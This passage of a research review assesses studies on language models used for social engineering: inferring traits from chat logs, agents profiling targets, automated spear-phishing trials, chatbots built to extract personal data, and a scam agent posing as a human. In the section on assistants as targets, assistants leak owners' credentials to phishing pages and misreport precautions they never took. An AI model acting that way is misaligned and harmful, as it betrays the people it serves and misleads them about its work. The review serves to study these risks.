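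The best source on real people whose details are known is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and asked their age, gender and country. They then removed messages in which people stated such details about themselves and had Llama 3.3, an older model that anyone can download, guess the answers from the rest.

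They report the results as F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted by group size, F1 averaged 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. It is unclear whether the researchers also removed place names from the messages, so the country score may be partly due to users naming their own city.

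The model did much worse here than on the Reddit data, especially on gender. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women. Its overall accuracy on gender was 76%, compared with the 66% it would have achieved by always answering "male", because two-thirds of the participants were men. It didn't correctly infer the age of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its explanations show that it made these mistakes because it tended to take technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in anything current as a sign of youth. It placed nearly half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the US or Britain.

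Part of the difference from 2023 is due to the choice of model, and a stronger model might rely less on stereotypes. But the tests also differed in that the Reddit test scored guesses only where a human reader had found a clue, while this one removed the plainest clues and scored a guess about every participant. An attacker working through a list of employees would face conditions similar to the second test's. Pretexts built on such guesses would also tend to be wrong for the same kinds of people each time.

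Before any filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in the histories contained personal information, most often about work or education. The model that sorted them put about 1.9% of the flagged messages, or roughly 8,000, under account credentials. That category covers whatever the model took for a login detail, so the number of working passwords could be far lower. A thief would normally have to get into someone's ChatGPT account before reading its history, so the history is more useful for a later theft.

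An assistant can also expose people through what it writes on their behalf. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that replies from three current models almost never stated a user's sensitive trait, such as diabetes, but let the recipient infer it in 16% to 25% of cases.

### How well people judge what they give away

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can recognize revealing remarks, since those who can could leave them out. They showed each of 240 US adults four short texts from the synthetic Reddit comments. Each text allowed a model to infer one of the eight facts. For every fact, participants rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that a model could infer it.

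On average, participants spotted the fact at risk 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five points on the scale counted as a yes. Only 8% of participants spotted all four, and 14% spotted none. Daily chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots. Participants were best at noticing that a text revealed a location (67%) and worst at noticing that it revealed an occupation (21%, well below chance). Occupation is also one of the more useful facts for a pretext about someone's work.

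The researchers then told participants which fact was at risk and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT when given the same request. Many people changed the wrong words. For example, one text said that an MBA had opened doors in the writer's career. One participant hid the qualification by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", but another removed the reference to a career and left "MBA" in the text.

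Rephrasing the text was the most common approach and the least effective. In a sample of 124 rewrites, 37% of those that rephrased the text worked, compared with 67% of those that replaced a detail with something more general. The researchers picked the sample to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the percentages are useful for comparing the approaches but are a poor estimate of how often either would work in practice.

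The participants worked with other people's texts, and people may take more care with facts about themselves. But the participants knew they were looking for leaks, while someone complaining about a junction on Reddit usually isn't checking for them.

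## 2023 to 2025: agents that search the web for facts about a person

In the Reddit test, researchers gave GPT-4 the comments to read. An attacker usually starts with less, perhaps a name and an employer, and must first find text about the person. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers went from giving models a prepared biography to testing agents that could find the facts themselves.

### Messages for 600 members of parliament

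In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) generated tailored messages for more than 600 British members of parliament (MPs). GPT-4 wrote a short program that downloaded the Wikipedia page of every MP elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 turned each page into a biography, and the models then wrote messages that mentioned details such as the MP's region, party and interests. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours for the main steps. The messages cost less than a cent each with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models.

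In the sample messages to one MP, the older GPT-3's was a form letter that could have gone to anyone in parliament, while GPT-4's mentioned the MP's trade-union family and earlier work in Europe and Central Asia. Hazell admits that parts of the messages seem exaggerated or contrived.

Hazell argues that costs this low could make ordinary people worth targeting too. The experiment shows that such messages are cheap to produce, but not that they would have worked, because Hazell sent none of them. The paper also doesn't report how many errors the biographies contained.

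It also involved very little searching. Unlike an accounts clerk, every MP has a Wikipedia page that a simple program can find. Each page is about one person, so the models never had to work out whether they had the right person.

### Contact details of computer scientists

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested agents that searched the web themselves. The agents started with only the names of the top ten universities in an international ranking. They had to list each university's computer science professors, then find every professor's email address, phone number, office address and personal web page.

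The researchers compared three versions of each model. One had no web access, one could run searches and see the short extracts that a search engine returns, and one could also open pages and follow links. The models date from mid-2024. Google's Gemini refused the task, and the other two did best when they could open pages:

| Detail | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names of professors | 570 | 612 |
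| Email address | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office address | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number | 71.4% | 62.4% |

The percentages are shares of the professors whose names the agent had got right. Kim and colleagues call the top figure, 95.9%, precision, but an attacker would probably get something lower. They asked for each detail five times and counted it as found if any of the five answers matched what human checkers saw online. Suppose each answer had the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least one right answer in five would be

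1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

This comes to 96% when *p* is only 47%. When *p* is 22%, it comes to 71%, which is GPT-4o's figure for phone numbers. Answers taken from the same staff page will usually agree, so a single answer was probably right much more often than these values of *p* imply. But an attacker left with several different phone numbers wouldn't know which one to call.

The table doesn't give recall for the names either, because the researchers didn't compare them with a complete list of professors. The paper's figure of 535.6 items retrieved by Claude is an average across the five kinds of detail, so the total was nearly 2,700.

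Web access mattered most for details that a model is unlikely to have memorised. Without it, Claude gave 1,384 names, of which 795 belonged to real computer science professors at those universities. This was more correct names than it found by browsing, but the other 589 were wrong. Search extracts alone often combined several professors' details, which led to wrong phone numbers and offices.

The researchers also had the agents find the students of 50 of the professors, and only the version that opened pages worked for this task. With it, Claude's precision and recall for student names were both above 90%. However, Claude found no student list on a tenth of the professors' sites because it tended to stop when a link was unclear, while GPT-4o kept clicking.

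In a separate test, the agents wrote social-media posts in the name of 50 professors. Three language models judged 93.9% of GPT-4o's posts on one topic authentic when GPT-4o could browse the web, and 75.5% when it could not. The researchers had no genuine posts on the same topic for comparison, so this is only weak evidence that the posts would fool a colleague.

The search-only version took an average of 9 seconds and cost 2.2 cents to collect one person's details, but it did worse on offices and phone numbers. Getting the results in the table would have cost more.

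### A survey of 60 people

Kim and colleagues then had the models write phishing emails to 60 volunteers, starting from nothing but each person's work email address. They didn't deliver the emails. Each volunteer read seven of them in an online survey and chose what they would do with each one. The shares who said they would click the link were as follows:

| Email | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
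| General, no web search | 10% | 21.7% |
| General, with web search | 20% | 26.7% |
| About login details, with web search | 25% | 33.3% |
| General, with web search and a sender from another institution | not tested | 46.7% |

Of the 60 volunteers, 28 (46.67%) said they would click on one kind of email. The abstract reports this share as an increase, stating that agents "boosted" the click rate by 46.67%. The first two rows show the effect of web search alone, which led six more people to say they would click for GPT-4o and three more for Claude. With 60 volunteers, a difference of three people could easily be due to chance.

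People may also respond differently to emails in a full inbox than they say they would in a survey. The volunteers knew the emails came from a study, and some of their answers seem inconsistent. Of the 16 who said they would click on the general email Claude wrote with web search, seven also rated it as probably or definitely phishing. Kim and colleagues chose a survey partly to avoid the ethical problems of sending deceptive emails, and partly so they could ask people for their reasons.

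Volunteers found that the emails written with web search were more detailed and matched them better, especially on their area of expertise. How well an email matched a volunteer's expertise was also strongly associated with how genuine they thought it was.

### Profiles of 101 volunteers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. They recruited the volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered a $5 gift card or a donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They explained the deception afterwards. An agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for information about roughly half of the volunteers and compiled a profile of each from publicly available sources (open-source intelligence). It usually stopped after two to five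 sources. A profile might cover someone's work, interests and collaborators.

The researchers scored the 51 profiles themselves:

| Score | Meaning | Share of profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct and sufficient information | 88% |
| 2 | Right person, but some or no correct information | 8% |
| 1 | Wrong person | 4% |

That is 45 good profiles, four thin ones and two about the wrong person. Each profile was scored as a whole, so the scores don't show how often individual facts were wrong. The agent also had details that an attacker might lack, because volunteers stated their university and field when they signed up. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this made it easy to find the right person, even when the name was common.

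The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published in February 2026, compares the 88% with a figure of 25% for 2023 as a sign of fast progress. But the two figures measure different things, because the 25% is the share of emails that needed no editing in 2023. The paper's results table has no 2023 figure for profiles.

To see how much work the agent saved, two of the researchers compiled profiles of four people by hand. They spent about 23 minutes per profile gathering the information and another 10 writing the email. The agent did both for about four cents.

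### What the click rates can show

The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. The control group received a lightly adapted spam email about a research workshop. A second group received one email written by human experts, which invited students to join interdisciplinary research projects. The other two groups received emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from the profiles. For one of these two groups, people could correct the profile or the text before sending the email.

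| Group | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The gap between the control and automated emails is too large to be due to chance, even in groups this small. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4% to 29% for the control group and 35% to 71% for the automated one. The tie between the automated emails and the experts' emails is much less certain, because with about 25 people in each group, either kind could be 20 percentage points better than the other.

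The results are also weaker evidence that reconnaissance helps than they first appear. The control email lacked personal detail, but it also made a different offer and was written differently from the automated ones, so any of these differences could explain the gap. The experts' email is a better comparison because it too offered research work to people at universities. Everyone in that group got the same text, with no research into individuals, and it did just as well as 26 individually researched messages. Knowing that these recipients were at a university may have been enough.

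The profiles may still have helped, for two reasons. First, about 40% of the people in the automated groups who explained their reaction said that the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Second, in 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link mistakenly ran on over a large block of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). If the mistake drew people's attention to the link, the expert emails' true click rate was below that of the automated emails. But these numbers are very small, and Heiding and colleagues note that the difference isn't statistically significant.

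According to the 2024 version, only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up, so some may never have opened the email. The click rate among people who read it was therefore probably higher than the rate among all 101. Dividing the number of clicks by 60 would overstate the rate among readers, though, because clicking itself counted as activity.

Nobody gave up a password, because the links led to a survey about the study. To estimate an attacker's profit, Heiding and colleagues had to guess how often a click would lead to money. Lacking better data, they used the rates at which clicks become sales in legitimate marketing, from 0.6% to 7.9%. They also estimated that a tool like theirs would cost about $16,000 to build. On those assumptions, an attacker in a low-wage country would have to target between 2,800 and 46,000 people to break even. The four cents per email is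 the cost of each additional target once the tool is built.

### How collection goes wrong

The most damaging mistake is to profile a namesake. An agent that picks the wrong Maria Silva may get the whole profile wrong, whereas one that invents a job title gets a single detail wrong. Checking the profile for contradictions won't catch the mistake, because the details all describe the same real person. Ordinary software has this problem too. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026), which is about searching for bad press as part of money-laundering checks, describes matching a name to a particular individual as a longstanding problem. *mimeo* (2026) presents a program that compiles the published work of well-known experts. It first checks for shared names to avoid merging, for example, an economist and a basketball coach.

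An agent can avoid mixing up many people who share a name by starting from something more distinctive, such as a work email address, which Kim and colleagues used for their phishing emails. A work address normally belongs to one person, but it may appear nowhere on the web except in a staff list.

Errors from stale pages are harder to detect because the agent has correctly read a page that is wrong. Kim and colleagues asked for every detail five times, partly because phone numbers change and websites disagree about them. Their checkers compared the answers with what was online, so a disconnected number would have counted as correct if an old page still listed it. The 71% figure for phone numbers may therefore be too high, even for the best of five answers. A former manager's name would be worse for an attacker than no name, because a real colleague would notice the mistake.

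Models also invent details, especially when they can't search. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and people then checked every fact the models returned. Four of the five models without web access produced no correct facts, though some mostly refused to answer. With web access, the share of correct facts ranged from under 1% for Meta AI, which returned about 18 facts per person, to 92% for GPT-4o. Results from one assistant therefore don't reliably predict another's.

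Chen and colleagues also built their own agent, which found far more than human experts did:

| Researcher | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |

At 93% accuracy, each of the Gemini version's profiles contains about seven wrong facts, and each of the GPT-4.1 version's contains about 21. The attacker doesn't know which facts are wrong. Someone writing an email can choose one detail that several websites confirm and ignore the rest. On a help-desk call, the help desk chooses the questions, so the experts' 15 reliable facts might be more useful than 96 with seven errors.

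Finally, there may be little information to find. Kim and colleagues noticed that students often had no contact details online or chose not to publish them. In the 2024 email test, four of the 51 profiles were of the right person but contained too little information. When Gemini lacked facts for posts it wrote in professors' names, it left blanks in square brackets for the research area. An attacker would notice those blanks, unlike an invented fact.

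### Whether academics resemble other people

Nearly all these results concern people who are unusually easy to look up. MPs have encyclopaedia entries, and professors have staff pages, publication lists and laboratory websites, often with their collaborators' names. Chen and colleagues call scholars a "worst-case" group for this reason, and chose them partly because their records made facts easier to check.

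The best comparison from this period comes from the 60-person survey, whose volunteers were 33 academic researchers and 27 people who worked elsewhere. Depending on the type of email, between 0% and 12% of the academics said that nothing in it matched them. Among the others, up to 41% (11 of 27) said this even about emails written with web search. The survey team had found these 27 through industry contacts who had worked with them before, so the 27 may well have been easier to look up than most employees.

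Academics may also react differently from company employees, because an unexpected invitation to join a research project is a normal email for a student or professor but not for an accounts clerk. The 54% click rates come from emails of about that kind, sent to people at universities who had signed up for a study and expected to hear from it, so they aren't a reliable forecast for a company's finance department.

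Two studies from 2026 went beyond academic web pages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used public social-media data, but for ethical reasons it had people rate the emails instead of measuring their effect on the targets. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 7,700 participants.

The bias towards visible people matters less if the attacker can choose the victim. Someone who needs one working login at a company of 5,000 can have an agent search for every employee at a few cents each, discard the thin results, and contact the handful whose conference talks, old staff pages and social-media accounts all clearly belong to the same person. The results for professors may be roughly accurate for the employees this attacker would contact.

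## 2025: how much people tell a chatbot built to ask

In the 2023 simulation of a chatbot with a hidden task, GPT-4 played the users, and there was no ordinary chatbot for comparison. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) filled both gaps. The researchers randomly assigned 502 real people to talk to one of 12 chatbots, nine of which were built to collect personal information.

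### Four ways of asking

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received $4 for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them only that the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. Afterwards, the researchers explained the real purpose and let participants withdraw their data.

The 12 chatbots combined three models that anyone can download (a small and a large version of Llama 3, and a small model from the French company Mistral) with four styles of conversation:

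- **Benign** chatbots simply chatted.
- **Direct** chatbots openly asked for personal information throughout.
- **User-benefit** chatbots dealt with the user's request first and then asked.
- **Reciprocal** chatbots did the same, but also offered sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences.

This gave about 42 people per chatbot and 125 per style. A program then searched each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information and counted what it found. Its results agreed well with those of a researcher who went through 60 of the conversations by hand.

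People told the benign chatbots almost nothing about themselves. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal information, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal chatbots came in between. Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit chatbots to collect the most, but about 54% of the direct chatbots also dealt with the user's request before asking for anything, without being instructed to, so the two styles differed less than intended.

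It is harder to explain why the reciprocal chatbots collected less personal information, because the researchers found no significant difference in how often the three malicious styles asked for it. Perhaps the sympathy and stories took up part of a short conversation. A few participants also found the stories artificial. This fits earlier research, summarized in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), in which the benefits of a chatbot's self-disclosure depend on how relevant and appropriate it seems.

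The large Llama model got significantly more information than the two small ones, and people didn't see it as riskier. The Mistral model tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges. All three are now well behind the best models, so a current chatbot might get more, though the trial can't show how much.

People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. A job title could help an attacker build a pretext, but few identity checks use hobbies. The operator of such a chatbot also can't choose who uses it, so someone who wants a particular accounts clerk's login would first have to get her to use the chatbot.

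### The comparison with a web form

Some of this disclosure might come from simply asking, which a web form can do too. To check, the researchers recruited another 50 people and offered them an optional form before a promised chat, saying that the details would make the chat more personal. They compared the results with those of two chatbots from the main trial, both running on the large Llama model:

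| | Web form | User-benefit chatbot | Reciprocal chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 40 | 43 |
| Disclosed something | 12 (24%) | 39 (97.5%) | 40 (93%) |
| Disclosed something beyond the form's listed fields | 3 (6%) | 37 (92.5%) | 39 (90.7%) |

The gap is very large, but the comparison favours the chatbots. The researchers chose the two chatbots that had collected the most, and they recruited the form group later instead of assigning people to it at random. The form also had a button for continuing without giving any data, which the chatbots lacked, although their users could ignore a question.

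The paper's main text also reports that more than 80% of chatbot users answered every request for personal data, compared with 6% of people given the form. According to the appendix, however, the 6% is the share of people who completed every field, while the chatbot figures, 84% and 88%, are the average share of questions to which people responded. A fairer comparison would use the average share of form fields that people filled in. That can't have been more than 24%, since only 12 of the 50 people given the form filled in anything, so the chatbots would still have got far more responses. All three people who completed the form gave false information.

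The conversations also produced more detailed information than the form. The form had a box for any other personal information, and the three people who used it wrote remarks such as "I like country music". One person who asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice told it how old the couple were when they met, when and where they were getting married, and that a parent disapproved. The intruder got into Sarah Palin's email by answering recovery questions, including one similar to "How did you meet?"

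### Suspicion and false answers

People said that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and that their questions were less relevant and less justified than those of the other two styles. They also rated these chatbots as a greater risk to privacy, but most people still gave them personal information.

The reciprocal chatbots aroused much less suspicion. Their ratings for trust, and for whether their questions seemed relevant and justified, did not differ significantly from those of the benign chatbots, which had hardly asked for anything.

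Many people protected themselves by lying. To find out whether participants were honest about this afterwards, Zhan and colleagues took 70 people who admitted giving false data and 70 who said they had not, and compared what they had told the chatbot with their Prolific records. They could check 61 of the 140, and 57 of those (93%) had described their own behaviour accurately. The 40 confirmed cases of people who admitted lying came from these styles:

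| Style | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|
| User-benefit | 17 |
| Direct | 16 |
| Reciprocal | 4 |
| Benign | 3 |

The table counts people, not the share of facts that were false. Someone who told a chatbot nothing checkable could not appear in it, which probably explains some of the benign group's low figure. The reciprocal chatbots also collected fewer facts, so there were fewer chances to catch a lie. But a fourfold difference between groups of similar size is hard to explain by that alone, and people's own reports of lying differed in the same direction.

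### More facts or truer ones

Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the "clear winner", even though it collected fewer facts than the other two malicious styles. Whether that is right depends on how the attacker plans to use the facts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct chatbot gets ten facts from each person and 70% are true, while a reciprocal one gets six and 95% are true. The direct chatbot still has more true facts, seven against 5.7. But the attacker doesn't know which they are. If a pretext uses three facts and each is true or false independently of the others, the chances that all three are right are:

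direct: 0.70³ ≈ 34%

reciprocal: 0.95³ ≈ 86%

The lies people tell are probably not independent, because someone who invents an age may well invent a job too. If 30% of people lied about everything and the rest about nothing, the direct figure would be 70%, and the gap would be much smaller.

For credential theft, getting true answers without raising suspicion probably matters more than getting many facts. One wrong detail may end a call to a help desk, and a target who is wary of a chatbot may be harder to deceive in the next message. Volume matters more to someone who sells data in bulk or wants a lot of text for a model to draw inferences from. The paper doesn't report how many true facts each style produced, which would settle much of this comparison.

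### The "12.5 times" figure

King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), gives the effect as "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. That number isn't in the paper or the text of Zhan and colleagues' conference slides, and the press release doesn't explain where it comes from. Readers can't recalculate it from published averages because the paper shows the amounts for each style only in a box plot.

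The 12.5 ratio may be correct for one pair of chatbots, but a ratio is a poor summary when the lower number is close to zero. If people told a benign chatbot 0.8 facts on average, 12.5 times as many would be ten facts, but if they told it 0.4, it would be only five. The press release also describes the reciprocal chatbots as the most effective, so a reader could assume that their sympathetic style produced the 12.5, although the blunter chatbots got more facts.

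### Who took part

Participants needed at least 500 completed Prolific tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. They were therefore very used to answering researchers' questions, and they may have trusted a university with information that they would have kept from an unknown company. Zhan and colleagues respond that many participants lied to the chatbot about details the researchers could already see in their Prolific records, which suggests that they were behaving as they would elsewhere. This is a good answer for the participants who lied, but those who told the truth may have done so because they trusted the university.

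Each person had only one conversation, and none of the chatbots tried to obtain a credential. A one-time code is much more sensitive than a job title, and the trial can't show how many people would tell a chatbot both.

It also counted any personal fact, whereas an attacker often wants a particular one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tested this with 84 people, three models and three kinds of task. Chatbots that adapted their approach to the user got the specific information they were after 73.3% of the time on average, which made this the most effective of the approaches tested. Taken together, the persuasive approaches raised success by 205.4% over chatbots that concealed their aim but made no special effort to persuade. An increase of 205.4% means roughly three times the original rate, so if both figures use the same measure, the comparison chatbots can have succeeded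 at most about

73.3% / 3.054 ≈ 24%

of the time. Success depended a good deal on what the conversation was about. Participants didn't detect the manipulation, and they rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. Many assumed that the chatbot needed the information in order to give good advice.

### A week of messages

Real deceptions can last for weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text message and then steer the victim into a fake investment. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations. Most were low-level scammers, and many of those were victims of trafficking.

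One trafficking victim said workers had to obtain "key information" in the first few conversations, including the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies and daily schedule. The team used it to decide whether to continue. Age, hobbies and job are also among the facts that people most often gave Zhan and colleagues' chatbots. Facts that seem harmless for account recovery can therefore still help criminals choose whom to pursue.

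All 34 scam-industry insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle to this was that trafficked labour was still cheaper. The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the 34 may not be typical of the industry.

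Gressel and colleagues then had 22 people exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. Participants thought both were human, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed a trust-building plan based on real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

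Participants trusted the agent significantly more than the human partner, and 46% installed the agent's app, compared with 18% for the human's. There were 22 participants, so about ten installed the agent's app and four installed the human's. Because everyone dealt with both partners, this difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may also have chosen based on which app they preferred.

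The human partners were also a weak benchmark, because they were messaging participants as part of their regular work and lacked a scammer's months of practice. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive". Some of the agent's advantage may have come from being attentive and always available, which an employee with other work would find hard to match.

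The agent posed as a human, so it gave up the advantage that the virtual interviewers had seemed to have, but participants trusted it anyway. Some suspected that it was an AI, and nearly all of them came to accept that it was human. It even recovered after forgetting a participant's name. Of the 22 participants, 20 later identified which partner was the AI, but the researchers had already told them that one was.

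Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, and the rest, unlike a real target, had agreed to keep talking. The researchers measured trust and whether people installed the app, but didn't count the personal facts people shared or ask for credentials. Still, persuading someone to install software is closer to credential theft than learning their hobbies is, because malicious software can copy saved passwords.

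### Models deceiving models

Trials like these are slow and raise ethical problems, so other researchers have models play both sides. For *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues generated 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese between one model playing a scammer and another playing an ordinary person. They used eight models and ten types of fraud, and capped each dialogue at ten turns.

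The scammer succeeded in only 4.1% to 5.4% of dialogues, depending on the language. The simulated victim explicitly recognised the scam in about a third of them. Another 30% to 41% ended without a result after an average of more than nine turns, so most had probably reached the turn limit. The rest broke down, mainly because a model's safety rules stopped it from continuing. Excluding the breakdowns would raise the success rate only to between 5% and 8%.

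These low rates are poor evidence that people would resist such scams, and Yuan and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how well real scams work. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because these refused to play the scammer from the first turn. All the simulated victims had the same generic character, and the setup had them reason privately about whether the other side was manipulating them, which few people do when a friendly stranger writes to them. The victims were often sceptical of requests for credentials, but they were models that had probably been trained on a great deal of security advice.

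Simulation also leaves out much of what decided the outcome in the trials with people. A simulated victim isn't lonely, doesn't look forward to the next message, and has no real age to lie about. People can also act outside the conversation, for example by phoning a relative to check a story. Simulations are more useful for finding patterns, such as how a victim tends to respond to false urgency. Researchers can then look for these patterns in real conversations, which may help detect attacks.

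### When the target is an assistant

The objection to simulated victims mostly doesn't apply when the intended victim is a model. People have begun to give AI assistants access to their messages, payments and passwords, and an attacker could try to deceive the assistant instead of its owner. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in this position. The money and apps were simulated, but the models were ones that people use.

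In each of 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, GPT-5.4 played an attacker who contacted the assistant by message, often posing as someone the owner knew. An attack succeeded if the assistant made an unauthorised payment or leaked a credential. The success rate depended heavily on the model and the language:

| Assistant | Chinese tasks | English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested |
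| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% |

The highest Chinese figure was 84.3%, for the small model Qwen3-8B. These rates are many times higher than those Yuan and colleagues reported, although models were again on both sides. He and colleagues allowed much longer conversations and wrote the attack plans themselves with advice from anti-fraud specialists, taking about an hour on each. When language models wrote the plans, the best success rate against Qwen3-8B was 31.3%. The results therefore show what a model can do with a skilled person's plan, and a model working alone would probably have done worse.

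The overall rates combine payments with leaked credentials, so they don't show how often an attacker obtained a login. But the researchers describe leaks as a recurring failure. In these cases, the attacker sent the assistant to a phishing page, and the assistant took the owner's real credentials from the password manager and entered them. The owner never saw a suspicious message, like an employee whose password a help desk resets for an impostor.

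The assistants rarely checked whom they were dealing with. On the Chinese tasks, they verified an average of about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and no model reached 32%. Some also reported precautions they hadn't taken, such as calling the police. Adding safety instructions cut GPT-5.4's failure rate on the Chinese tasks from 18.1% to 0.6%. But in a separate test, the instructions also raised the share of genuine requests from real contacts that it wrongly refused, from 45% to 55%.

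The tasks had four levels of difficulty, and the third bears most directly on reconnaissance. On the two easier levels, the attacker knew little about the owner, and the assistant could check a story with the family. On the third, the attacker had detailed personal information, such as medical records and past payments, and the assistant could no longer check. Attacks succeeded much more often at this level. He and colleagues attributed the rise to the loss of verification, but the attacker also knew more. No level combined detailed knowledge with working verification, so the test can't show how much each change contributed.

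## 2026: personalised phishing and re-identification tested at scale

The 54% click rate for automated emails in 2024 came from 26 volunteers. In 2026, Czybik and colleagues reported a much larger experiment on all 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. These employees hadn't volunteered, as the researchers ran the experiment as part of the university's compulsory phishing training.

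### The Braunschweig experiment

The researchers started with only email addresses. Web searches found public information linked to 4,010 of them (52%). For most of these people, software read the top five search results, wrote a profile and composed an email, typically a conference invitation or an offer to collaborate. The software ran on small models that anyone can download, because the university's privacy rules excluded commercial services. The researchers read every email before any were sent and removed four.

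A senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same job by hand for 100 people chosen at random from the 4,010, spending five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each person. Most other employees got one of two generic emails, either a human-written password-reset message for the university's file-sharing service or a GPT-4o-written invitation to a survey about internal communication.

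A week before the first emails, employees learned in a briefing that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious. The researchers exempted their server from the university's spam filter, so the results reflect only people's behaviour. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise and wasn't asked for a password.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
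|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues say they calculate click rates from delivered emails, and they do so for their headline figures of 3.7%, 4.1% and 24.2%. But their 10.0% for automated tailoring is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, it is 10.4%, so the reported figure slightly understates the click rate for these emails.

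The person's lead over the models is too large to be due to chance, although with 99 recipients the person's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. A good model could well beat the measured rate of 24.2%, because it is one researcher's score at seven minutes per target. The paper nevertheless treats it as an upper bound on what better models might achieve.

### Whether tailoring "almost triples" the click rate

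According to the conference abstract by Czybik and colleagues, automated tailoring "almost triples the click rate compared to generic phishing strategies". The paper gives the increase as 2.74 times. That number matches a calculation that counts the human-written tailored emails too:

(354 / 3,276) / (144 / 3,653) = 10.8% / 3.9% ≈ 2.74

Excluding the person's 24 clicks lowers the ratio slightly, to 2.6. Who received which email is a larger problem.

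Only employees with public information about them could get a tailored email. All 3,731 employees without any went into the generic groups, where they made up 86% of the recipients. Of the emails sent to them, 17% never arrived, which suggests that more of their accounts were out of use than those of other employees. Comparing the tailored and generic groups as a whole therefore mixes the effect of tailoring with the differences between employees with and without public information.

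To account for this, the researchers randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive the generic emails, and reported the results in an appendix. The table below combines the two generic emails and gives all rates as shares of delivered emails. The profile lengths are for the profiles the software wrote.

| Recipients | Tailored by models | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
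| Medium profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
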